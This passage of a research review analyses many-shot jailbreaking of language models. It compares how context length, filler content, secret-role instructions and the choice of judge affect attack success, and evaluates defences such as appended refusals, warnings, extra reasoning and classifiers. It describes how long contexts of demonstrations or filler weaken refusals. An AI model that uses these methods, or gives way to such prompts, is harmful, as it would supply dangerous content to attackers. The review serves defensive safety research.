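Harmful demonstrations produced the three-phase pattern of rise, fall and recovery most clearly. Success peaked at 49% with two demonstrations, or about 500 tokens, stayed below 5% from 8 to 256 demonstrations, and rose to 85% at 512. Most other fillers produced a similar pattern, but with the early peak at different lengths. The pattern was weaker in several other models. Against Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, harmful demonstrations succeeded at most 10% of the time, and never with four or more, while essays reached 44% success at 8,000 tokens.

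Kim and colleagues conclude that length is the main factor and that harmful content is unnecessary. The second claim is well supported, at least when an attacker also uses the secret-role instruction. Essays and placeholder text contain no evidence that the assistant is willing to do harm, so the prior explanation, which depends on informative demonstrations, cannot account for their success.

The first half is harder to accept. At 8,000 tokens, the success rate in the table ranges from 2% to 91% depending on the filler, so content matters greatly even at a fixed length. A single safe question and answer, about 250 tokens long, raised the rate from 3% to 83%, and a context that short can hardly have weakened the model's refusals by its length. Perhaps one ordinary exchange makes the model more willing to follow the instruction at the top of the prompt. If refusals weakened steadily as the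 context grew, the success rate should also rise steadily, but for most fillers it fell between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Varying the length of the demonstrations also gave mixed results. When the harmful examples filled the context window, the success rate against Llama 3.1 70B was 80% to 88%, whether there were 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. At 8,000 tokens, however, it was 6% with long examples, 2% with medium ones and 68% with short ones. Kim and colleagues describe this as a difference in when the middle phase begins, but the gap is too large to dismiss over much of the range.

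Results also varied between models. Against Gemini 1.5 Pro, the one commercial model in the study, attacks using 512 different harmful examples succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 3% for 512 copies of a single safe example. Attacks using essays succeeded 49% of the time at their best length, slightly above the best result for harmful examples, 46%.

### The jump near the end of the window

Length has its clearest effect in the last part of the context window. With 512 short examples about criminal activity, or roughly 70,000 tokens, attacks on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 12% of the time. With 916 examples, which nearly filled the window, they succeeded every time. This rise is far more abrupt than one would expect from the slow accumulation of evidence.

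This jump does not depend on the secret-role instruction. With a harmless instruction and harmful demonstrations, the success rates were as follows, in per cent.

| Model | 64 demonstrations | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 2 | 10 | 92 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
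| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 78 |

Models often work poorly near their maximum context length, so the jump may reflect a general breakdown rather than a specific loss of refusal. A model that no longer produces sensible answers may fail to refuse, and the judge, GPT-4o, might have counted some of these answers as successes because its instructions told it to decide mainly whether the model had accepted or rejected the request. The judge was 96% accurate on 500 examples from existing datasets, but those were not answers from models near their maximum context length. Testing the models on harmless questions at the same lengths would help show whether they could still answer normally.

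Kim and colleagues tested a harmless instruction only with harmful demonstrations, and harmless filler only with the secret-role instruction. Their results therefore don't show whether a long harmless context is enough to make a model answer a plainly stated harmful request, which is the most important gap in the evidence for the length explanation.

### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

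The comparison most relevant to safety training is between the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. As the learning explanation predicts, harmful demonstrations made the base model more likely to give harmful answers, and safe ones had little effect. Kim and colleagues found that instruction tuning reversed this pattern. The instruct model resisted harmful demonstrations better than the base model but was more vulnerable after safe ones. Attacks on it succeeded 14% to 22% of the time after one to eight safe demonstrations, compared with 10% or less after the same number of harmful ones.

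One reading is that training taught the model to refuse whenever the conversation already contains harmful answers. Meta had fine-tuned its Llama 3 models on this kind of prompt, with safe answers at the end, and a model can do well on such data by learning that rule. The rule doesn't help when the attacker fills the context with recipes or translations, because there are no harmful answers to trigger a refusal.

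Training on harmful demonstrations alone could therefore block the best-known version of the attack and leave others working. To block those too, developers would also need examples of refusals after long stretches of harmless conversation, documents and nonsense. The supervised dataset that Anil and colleagues built included harmless demonstrations followed by a harmful question, but none of its prompts had more than ten demonstrations. Tests of a defence should also use these different kinds of filler, because otherwise a model may score well by recognising the test.

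But the instruct model's greater vulnerability after safe examples could have a simpler explanation. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, and the prompts in this comparison appear to have included the instruction to play a secret role. A base model may play the role badly whatever the surrounding context, so its low success rate after safe examples need not reflect a tendency to refuse. The instruct model may be both more inclined to refuse and better at following an attacker's instructions. Repeating the comparison with a harmless instruction would separate these effects.

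Even on the first reading, the result gives little support to the length explanation. The instruct model was most vulnerable after a few safe examples, and the attack success rate fell to zero by 128 examples. Instruction tuning changed the effect of different kinds of content, mostly in short contexts.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the conflict with Anil and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. Kim and colleagues plotted both the NLL of harmful answers and the success rate for Llama 3.1 8B. As they added harmful demonstrations, the NLL fell consistently, while the success rate stayed near zero at most lengths. They had only 50 responses at each length, so a low success rate is compatible with the steady scaling that Anil and colleagues describe.

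Kim and colleagues instead conclude that NLL is a poor measure because it tends to fall as any context grows. This worry is reasonable, since a longer prompt gives a model more clues about wording and style, but it cannot be the whole explanation. After Anthropic's targeted fine-tuning, the NLL of benign answers stopped falling as benign demonstrations accumulated, while the NLL of harmful answers kept falling as harmful demonstrations accumulated. A direct check would measure the NLL of the same harmful answer after equal lengths of harmful and harmless examples. If the two curves had the same exponent, the original measurements would be very weak evidence about learning harmful behaviour.

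The choice of measure does not explain why success rates differ so much. With 205 demonstrations and no added jailbreak, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 39% to 73% of requests, depending on the category. With a harmless instruction, none of Kim and colleagues' six main models exceeded 10% at 256 demonstrations, although the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B reached about 40% at around 128. Their rates are lower partly because they kept only requests that several models had refused. The models matter too, since Claude 2.0 was older and Meta had trained the Llama models against this attack.

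The dialogue format may be just as important. Kim and colleagues marked the speakers with the plain words "User" and "Assistant". In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests almost never succeeded when invented tags marked the speakers inside a single user message. If Kim and colleagues also put the whole dialogue in one user message, their results of zero for the same model are unsurprising. Those results would then show that the model discounts conversations it recognises as quoted, and reveal little about how it responds to what looks like its own past behaviour.

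The adversarial instruction explains why attack success peaks early and then falls, which is the strangest part of the disagreement. With a harmless instruction, the peak disappears in the six main models, and success stays near zero until close to the end of the context window. The adversarial instruction is itself a jailbreak, so success may fall in the middle phase because the harmful demonstrations help the model detect an attack that would otherwise have worked. That would also be an effect of the context, but a different one from the effect Anil and colleagues measured.

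Anil and colleagues generated their demonstrations with a model not trained to refuse, whereas Kim and colleagues collected theirs from public datasets such as AdvBench and BeaverTails. Kim and colleagues suggest that novel harmful examples may be more effective. Developers may well have used the public datasets in safety training, in which case the models could have learned to recognise them.

This might explain why the two teams disagree about topics. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied demonstrations over demonstrations on a single subject. With the context window nearly full, the success rate against Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 43% with examples about discrimination to 100% with examples about crime, and the varied set reached 85%. Discrimination was also the weakest subject in the experiment on Claude, but here it did not fail completely. Almost everything worked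 on this model at that length, so the comparison is a poor test of what the model learned from the examples.

### Long documents instead of demonstrations

Long contexts often reduce safety even outside many-shot attacks. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) paired 1,543 risky instructions with web documents on the same subjects, averaging about 5,400 words. Llama 3.1 8B responded safely to 74% of the instructions alone but only 13% with the documents, and GPT-4o's rate of safe responses fell from 74% to 40%.

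The scoring exaggerates the drop, because a model given a document counted as safe only if it responded safely both when the instruction came before the document and when it came after. If a model responded safely 74% of the time in each position, and the two results were independent, it would score only 55%. But the drop for Llama 3.1 8B is much too large for this to be the main cause.

Lu and colleagues studied the effect of context length using 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words. They ranked the paragraphs by relevance and built contexts of different sizes from the most relevant ones. The safety of the Llama 3.1 models declined steadily as the context grew. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply between no context and 500 words, then levelled off. The researchers suspect that relevance matters more than length for the GPT models, because the shortest contexts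 already contained the most relevant material.

A separate experiment on 400 cases kept the length fixed. All four models were least safe with a relevant document, while random words and irrelevant documents had similar effects to each other. The kind of text made less difference to the Llama models than to the GPT models. Length therefore seems to contribute much more to the problem for Llama 3.1 than for GPT-4o.

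These results come from a different kind of task. None of the contexts consisted of demonstrations, and a relevant document can supply harmful material that the model only has to summarise or rewrite. The results show that a model can become less safe without examples of an assistant misbehaving in its context, but not how much of the many-shot effect has the same cause.

### Does length alone weaken refusal?

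Padding does not make every model refuse less, as it would if refusal simply faded with length. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, on harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high throughout. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of the tasks at first. According to the paper's abstract, this fell to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the results section describes a fall to half the original level.

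Grok's score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero at the same length, so fewer refusals did not mean that it became more useful to an attacker. GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless tasks halved, and the team suspects that some of its new refusals had nothing to do with safety training. These results make it unlikely that refusal always weakens as the context grows. They also show why researchers need to measure ability alongside refusal at long lengths, which was not done for the jump near the end of the window.

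A more specific version of the length explanation is dilution, in which the harmful part of a prompt loses influence because it makes up a smaller share of the text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested dilution separately from length in 15 safety classifiers, which are programs that screen text for harmful content. When they surrounded harmful passages with text from Wikipedia, the share detected fell from 76% at 250 words to 25% at 32,000 words. When they reached the same length by repeating the harmful passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%.

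Most of the loss therefore came from dilution. In six of the classifiers, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew. Chen, Wu and Hu also found that showing the classifiers only the harmful passage raised detection from 48% to 70%, while showing them the same amount of random filler lowered it to 24%.

If chat models detect harm much as a classifier does, harmless filler should hide a harmful request better than harmful demonstrations, which are themselves signs of danger. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.1 70B at 2,000 tokens, where attacks succeeded 90% of the time with safe examples and 4% with harmful ones. Dilution would then be a separate weakness from the original form of many-shot jailbreaking, in which nearly all of the context is harmful. The comparison is loose, though, because a classifier only has to label text,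 whereas a chat model has to decide how to answer.

Other studies also find that a harmful aim can become less likely to trigger a refusal in a long context. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), 15 leading models were less likely to refuse when they had to piece the request together from scattered fragments, particularly in longer contexts. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that agents refuse harmful requests less often as tool output accumulates after the request, and that repeating the request just before the final answer reduces this problem. A many-shot prompt already puts the request last, so distance from the request cannot explain why it works.

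Instructions at the start of the prompt might instead lose influence as they get farther from the response. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compares a safety instruction at the start of the prompt with changes to the model's activations at every token. The instruction was competitive in short contexts, but the activation changes lost less of their effect as the context grew. Distance could therefore explain some failures of written safety instructions, but refusal learned in training has no position in the prompt, so it can't weaken in this way.

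Zhang and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that content matters. They kept the number of demonstrations at eight and varied how many were harmful, testing seven models that accept both images and text. The table shows the percentage of attacks through text that succeeded.

| Model | No demonstrations | 2 of 8 harmful | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 12 | 29 | 35 | 36 |
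| Gemini 3.5 | 19 | 17 | 30 | 36 | 40 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21 | 26 | 39 | 50 | 53 |

When only two of eight demonstrations were harmful, they had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.5, although the prompt was about as long as one with eight harmful demonstrations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 42% of the time when the eight demonstrations came from eight categories of harm, but only 26% when they all came from one category. The effect of variety agrees with the original experiment on Claude but disagrees with the results on public datasets.

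Zhang and colleagues also distorted the inputs in their demonstrations to strengthen the attack, so their success rates are not comparable with those from ordinary many-shot prompts. Their longest prompts had only 12 demonstrations, too few for length to matter much. An equivalent test with hundreds of demonstrations, in base and instruct versions of the same model, would show whether content still has this much influence where the attack is strongest.

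## Results on released models and safeguards outside training

A released model has already been through safety training, and a commercial one usually has filters and hidden instructions around it. Outsiders can rarely remove these protections, and any of them could cause a low attack success rate. Tests of released models therefore show how well the attack still works, but rarely why. Safeguards added around a model provide better evidence about the cause, because some of them restore refusals without changing the weights.

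### Models released from 2023 to 2025

Anil and colleagues tested five models from four developers on yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Around 128 demonstrations were enough for all five to adopt the trait. With enough demonstrations, every NLL curve became a straight line on a log-log plot. The scaling is therefore not specific to Anthropic's training. But safety training probably covers such questions only lightly, since answering "yes" to one doesn't give anyone dangerous information.

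A separate group within the team replicated the attack on HarmBench, a harder test. The group tried 200 harmful requests on Claude 2.0, using demonstrations drawn from other models' answers already collected for HarmBench. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests, against 2% for the best earlier attack tested on this model in HarmBench. Combining the demonstrations with other jailbreaks raised the rate to around 40%. The gap is unlikely to be the result of GPT-4, the group's judge, counting too many answers as harmful, because when GPT-4 disagreed with HarmBench's own labels, it usually called the answer harmless.

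Chen and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of later models, reporting success rates in per cent on HarmBench and on AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. The table also includes Crescendo, the attack that approaches a harmful request gradually.

| Model | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 86.2 |
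| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 39.5 | 43.5 | 48.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 10.1 | 46.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 10.2 | 57.0 | 88.9 |

Chen and colleagues label these results as coming from 32 demonstrations, but this conflicts with their text, which reports Llama's highest rate as 63.5% at 64 demonstrations and a rise in Qwen's rate from 22.0% at 32 demonstrations to 39.5% at 256. The many-shot figures may therefore be each model's highest rate.

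The attack succeeded much less often against the two commercial models than against the small open ones. Chen and colleagues did not vary the number of demonstrations for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they did for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The success rate against both rose with more demonstrations, reaching 10.7% and 12.1% respectively at 256. The pattern from 2023 still holds in these models, though at much lower rates.

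GPT-4o is not generally resistant to jailbreaks, since Crescendo succeeded against it on every AdvBench request. Its low rate under the many-shot attack may be because OpenAI had prepared for that attack in particular. When Anil and colleagues announced the attack in April 2024, Anthropic had already briefed other developers and added mitigations to its own systems. Commercial models released since then may have had targeted training, input filters or both, so they are poor evidence about what standard safety training achieves.

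Results for the same model also vary widely between studies. For Llama 3.1 8B, measured success was zero in Kim and colleagues' tests with a harmless instruction, about 45% on one of Ackerman and Panickssery's question sets, and 63.5% in the result above. The three teams used different requests, prompt formats and judges. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that the judge alone can greatly change the measured success rate. A keyword search counted 96.0% of attacks in less widely spoken languages as successful, while a language model grading the answers counted 2.7%.

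### What developers disclose about newer models

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, which they publish when they release a model. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes multi-turn tests of harmful requests but no test of many-shot jailbreaking. In the multi-turn tests, another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards harm, using a persona and tactics written by policy experts. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

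Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before it knew what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic says it is still working on making the model's safety judgements reliable over long conversations. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved broadly like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations. Its answers tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm, but it did better on a new multi-turn test about elections.

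In these tests the model writes its own replies, so a long run of compliant answers builds up only if the model has already begun to comply. The tests therefore can't replace a many-shot curve. The contents list doesn't include a many-shot test, but readers can't infer anything from that. Anthropic may have fixed the problem, tested for it without publishing the result, or stopped testing.

In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages.

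That differs from a many-shot attack because nobody has inserted examples of an assistant misbehaving. It is consistent with refusal fading as the context grows, but also with gradual persuasion, in which each small concession makes the next more likely. OpenAI published no measurements that would distinguish these explanations.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new set of long conversations about self-harm, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable, and reported that safety held up better over long conversations in the October version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described a further update that improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm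 and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the number of remaining failures is unknown. The update combined new training with short notes about earlier warning signs, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

So developers can make models safer in long conversations when they work on the problem directly, much as Ackerman and Panickssery did for many-shot prompts. But none of these disclosures includes an exponent for many-shot prompts, or even their success rates at several lengths.

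### Warnings and refusals added to the prompt

Anil and colleagues tried two defences on Claude 2.0 that change only the prompt. The first puts 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal, before the attacker's text. The second adds a paragraph before that text saying that the coming question might be a trick and that the model is free to refuse, and a sentence after it reminding the model to reply only if doing so fits its principles.

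With 205 harmful demonstrations and no defence, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. The 20 refusals reduced this to 54%, and the warning reduced it to 2%. The warning also kept success low with shorter prompts. (The main text says that these figures are for requests about deception, while the appendix describes 256 questions from every category of harm.)

The small effect of the refusals is roughly what we would expect if the model simply weighed examples against each other. If each refusal cancelled one harmful demonstration, the attack would still be as strong as one with 185 demonstrations. The warning is much shorter than 20 questions and answers, so it is very unlikely to work by acting as a few more safe examples. It is an instruction, and it suggests that the demonstrations may be part of a trick, which would make them poor evidence of how the assistant should behave. In the terms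 of the prior explanation, the warning may reduce the likelihood ratio of each demonstration as well as the prior.

Position could matter too, since part of the warning was at the end of the prompt and the refusals were not. Chen and colleagues tested position directly with their defence, SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example after the user's request in every prompt. The example is a question about bypassing security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. SafeEnd reduced the many-shot success rate to between 3.5% and 4.5% on all four models in the table above. When the researchers varied the number of demonstrations from 32 to 256 on four models, the rate stayed at about 4% or less.

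They then moved the same example to other places in the prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the success rates in per cent and the resulting fall in the log odds of success. Under Bayes' rule, evidence adds to the log odds.

| Position of the refusal | Success, HarmBench | Fall in log odds | Success, AdvBench | Fall in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5 | – | 74.8 | – |
| Before the demonstrations | 58.0 | 0.23 | 69.0 | 0.29 |
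| Among the demonstrations | 42.5 | 0.86 | 51.2 | 1.04 |
| After the request | 4.2 | 3.68 | 4.5 | 4.14 |

The same few words had roughly 15 times as much effect at the end as at the start. This result counts against the simplest version of the prior explanation, in which the order of the evidence makes no difference.

### Why the end of the prompt matters

The model might give less weight to older text, as Gupta and colleagues found with coin flips. Suppose that each demonstration after the refusal shrinks the refusal's effect by the same factor. Half of the demonstrations follow a refusal in the exact middle, so its effect there should be the geometric mean of its effects at the two ends:

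√(0.23 × 3.68) ≈ 0.92

The measured value on HarmBench is 0.86. For AdvBench, the same calculation gives 1.09, and the measured value is 1.04. This is surprisingly close, although three positions are very few, and treating an average over many requests as a single probability is only a rough approximation.

Forgetting at this rate can't be the whole explanation, because it would apply to the harmful demonstrations too. If there were 32 of them, each would shrink the effect of earlier text by about 8%, and the attack would gain almost nothing beyond a few dozen demonstrations. That is consistent with Llama's peak at 64 demonstrations in the same study, but not with the results for Qwen, whose attack success rate kept rising up to 256, or Claude 2.0, whose rate was still rising at 205.

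In the final position, unlike the others, the refusal also comes between the request and the model's answer. No one appears to have tested a refusal placed after the last demonstration but before the request. If that worked nearly as well, recency would be the likely cause; otherwise, something about coming after the request would matter.

Chen and colleagues explain their defence as a reversal of activation drift, in which the added example pushes the request's activation back towards refusal. This cannot be literally true when the example comes after the request, because models such as Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, and later tokens do not affect the activations of earlier ones. In that case the defence must work at later positions, closer to where the answer begins, so a model can still refuse after the request's activation has drifted.

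The wording of the example may also have helped. Chen and colleagues checked that every harmful question in their demonstrations began with "How can I", and the question in the safety example begins the same way. The model may therefore process the refusal as the latest entry in the attacker's list. The defence might work less well against demonstrations in another format, and Chen and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about it and could adapt.

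### Whether the ability to refuse is lost or outweighed

A long run of harmful demonstrations seems to outweigh a model's ability to recognise and refuse a harmful request, rather than disable it. The warning and the single refusal each restored refusals in most cases, without any change to the weights. A short piece of text should not be able to do this if the demonstrations had disabled the ability.

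Chen and colleagues found little sign that the defence makes models refuse harmless requests, which is evidence against the idea that the model only copies earlier answers. A model that only copied would comply after hundreds of compliant answers and refuse after a fresh refusal, whatever the request. With the defence in place, Llama 3.1 8B refused 9.2% of harmless prompts that look suspicious, compared with 9.0% without it. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems went from 78.1 to 77.8. The largest relative change was in Qwen, whose refusals on another harmless set doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%.

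So the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones when a refusal comes after them. However, these harmless prompts had no harmful demonstrations before them. An attack may leave the model so prone to imitation that it would copy whatever came last. Giving the model a harmless request after 256 harmful demonstrations, with the refusal added at the end, would settle this. If the model answered the request, it would still be distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones rather than copying the refusal.

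Fine-tuning did worse in the same comparison. With two methods that train models against harmful multi-turn conversations, many-shot attacks on Llama still succeeded 25% and 28% of the time on HarmBench. One of the methods also raised refusals of the harmless but suspicious prompts from 9% to 28%. The comparison comes from the paper that proposed the rival defence, so it needs independent confirmation. The results are consistent with the view that the model already has the trained ability, and that a reminder in the right place can do more than further training.

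Even without an attack, text in the prompt can greatly change how often a model refuses. In Anthropic's tests of single harmful requests, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time with no system prompt, which is a developer's standing instruction at the start of a conversation. With the safety instructions that Anthropic uses in its chat product, it did so 99.53% of the time, so the rate of harmful responses fell by a factor of about 11. These instructions came at the start, but only one short request separated them from the answer.

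A warning that outweighs the demonstrations in one prompt may not do so in every prompt. If it only subtracts a fixed amount from the log odds of compliance, enough further demonstrations will overcome it. The flat success rates up to 205 and 256 demonstrations are encouraging, but rates of 2% to 4% are too close to a judge's error rate to reveal a slow rise. Anil and colleagues and Chen and colleagues do not report NLL curves with these defences in place, so it is unknown whether the added text reduces the exponent or, like standard safety training, only raises the curve.

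Repeated sampling can also produce a success when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request in a set, and their language-model judge rated at least one answer a success for half of the requests.

### More time to reason

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning comes after the request, like the safety example in SafeEnd, so it might let a model recover from the demonstrations. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning helps. They used two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, which they say OpenAI had not trained to resist the many-shot attack.

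In one set of tests, the models had to solve mathematics problems and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker put worked examples there that followed a false rule, such as always answering 42 or giving seven times the correct answer. The models were more likely to follow the false rule when there were more examples. But for any number of examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the models spent more computation on reasoning. When the rule was to multiply the answer by seven, small increases in reasoning initially helped the attacker, probably because the models needed some computation to apply the rule.

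More reasoning therefore counteracted the demonstrations but did not remove their effect, which still grew with length until the models reasoned enough to suppress it. This is further evidence that a model can follow its original instructions after seeing many examples that contradict them. However, the tests did not involve refusals. They used mathematics problems, which have one right answer, and an unambiguous instruction to ignore the marked text.

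The results on harmful requests were less clear. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, or up to 25% when Zaremba and colleagues rephrased the requests in the past tense. More reasoning gave no obvious protection in either case. When they inspected the answers, they often found it hard to tell whether one had broken the rules, and they suspect that reasoning cannot help when the rule is ambiguous. That is plausible, but it makes the experiment weak evidence about whether reasoning restores refusal on clearly dangerous requests. The low success rates also make scaling hard to measure.

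Reasoning may also protect less well against stronger attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a 2026 follow-up, notes that the benefit fades when attackers can use a model's gradients or attack through images, but argues that extra reasoning can still help in those cases.

### Separate classifiers

Companies also use separate classifiers that read the prompt, the answer or both, and block what they judge to be dangerous. Suppose that a classifier misses a fixed share m of harmful answers. The probability that a harmful answer reaches the user is then m · P(n), where P(n) is the probability that the model writes it after n demonstrations. Taking minus the logarithm and using the power law for the model gives

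−log(m · P(n)) = C · n^(−α) + K + log(1/m)

The classifier raises the floor for the whole system without changing C or α. If it misses 2% of harmful answers, it adds 3.9 to the floor. Unlike the protection from a higher C, this protection lasts as the prompt gets longer. In practice, m may change with length. A prompt with hundreds of harmful answers gives a classifier many chances to notice something wrong, but *LongGuard* found that classifiers detect less in longer texts.

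According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has additional safeguards that block certain requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Given the same prompt, the underlying network would have the same NLL curve under either name, but the safeguards would reduce the amount of harmful material that reaches Fable's users. Anthropic expects the safeguards to keep blocking some harmless work and does not expect them to be perfectly robust. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that some content has got past its classifiers because they rated it as less serious than it was.

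Classifiers can make test results misleading about the model itself. *For Research Purpose Only* (November 2026) reports a 0% success rate for prompts with 256 demonstrations against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but explains that OpenAI's filters blocked the prompts before the model could answer. The result shows that the service stopped these prompts, but it provides no evidence about the model's exponent.

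Product design can have a similar effect. Anil and colleagues note that the plain form of the attack needs API access, because chat products such as ChatGPT do not let users insert invented assistant turns. Removing role tags from users' text serves the same purpose.

Developers can test their own models without the extra safeguards used in production. Anthropic already does this in its harmful-request tests, and could measure a many-shot curve for its current models in the same way.
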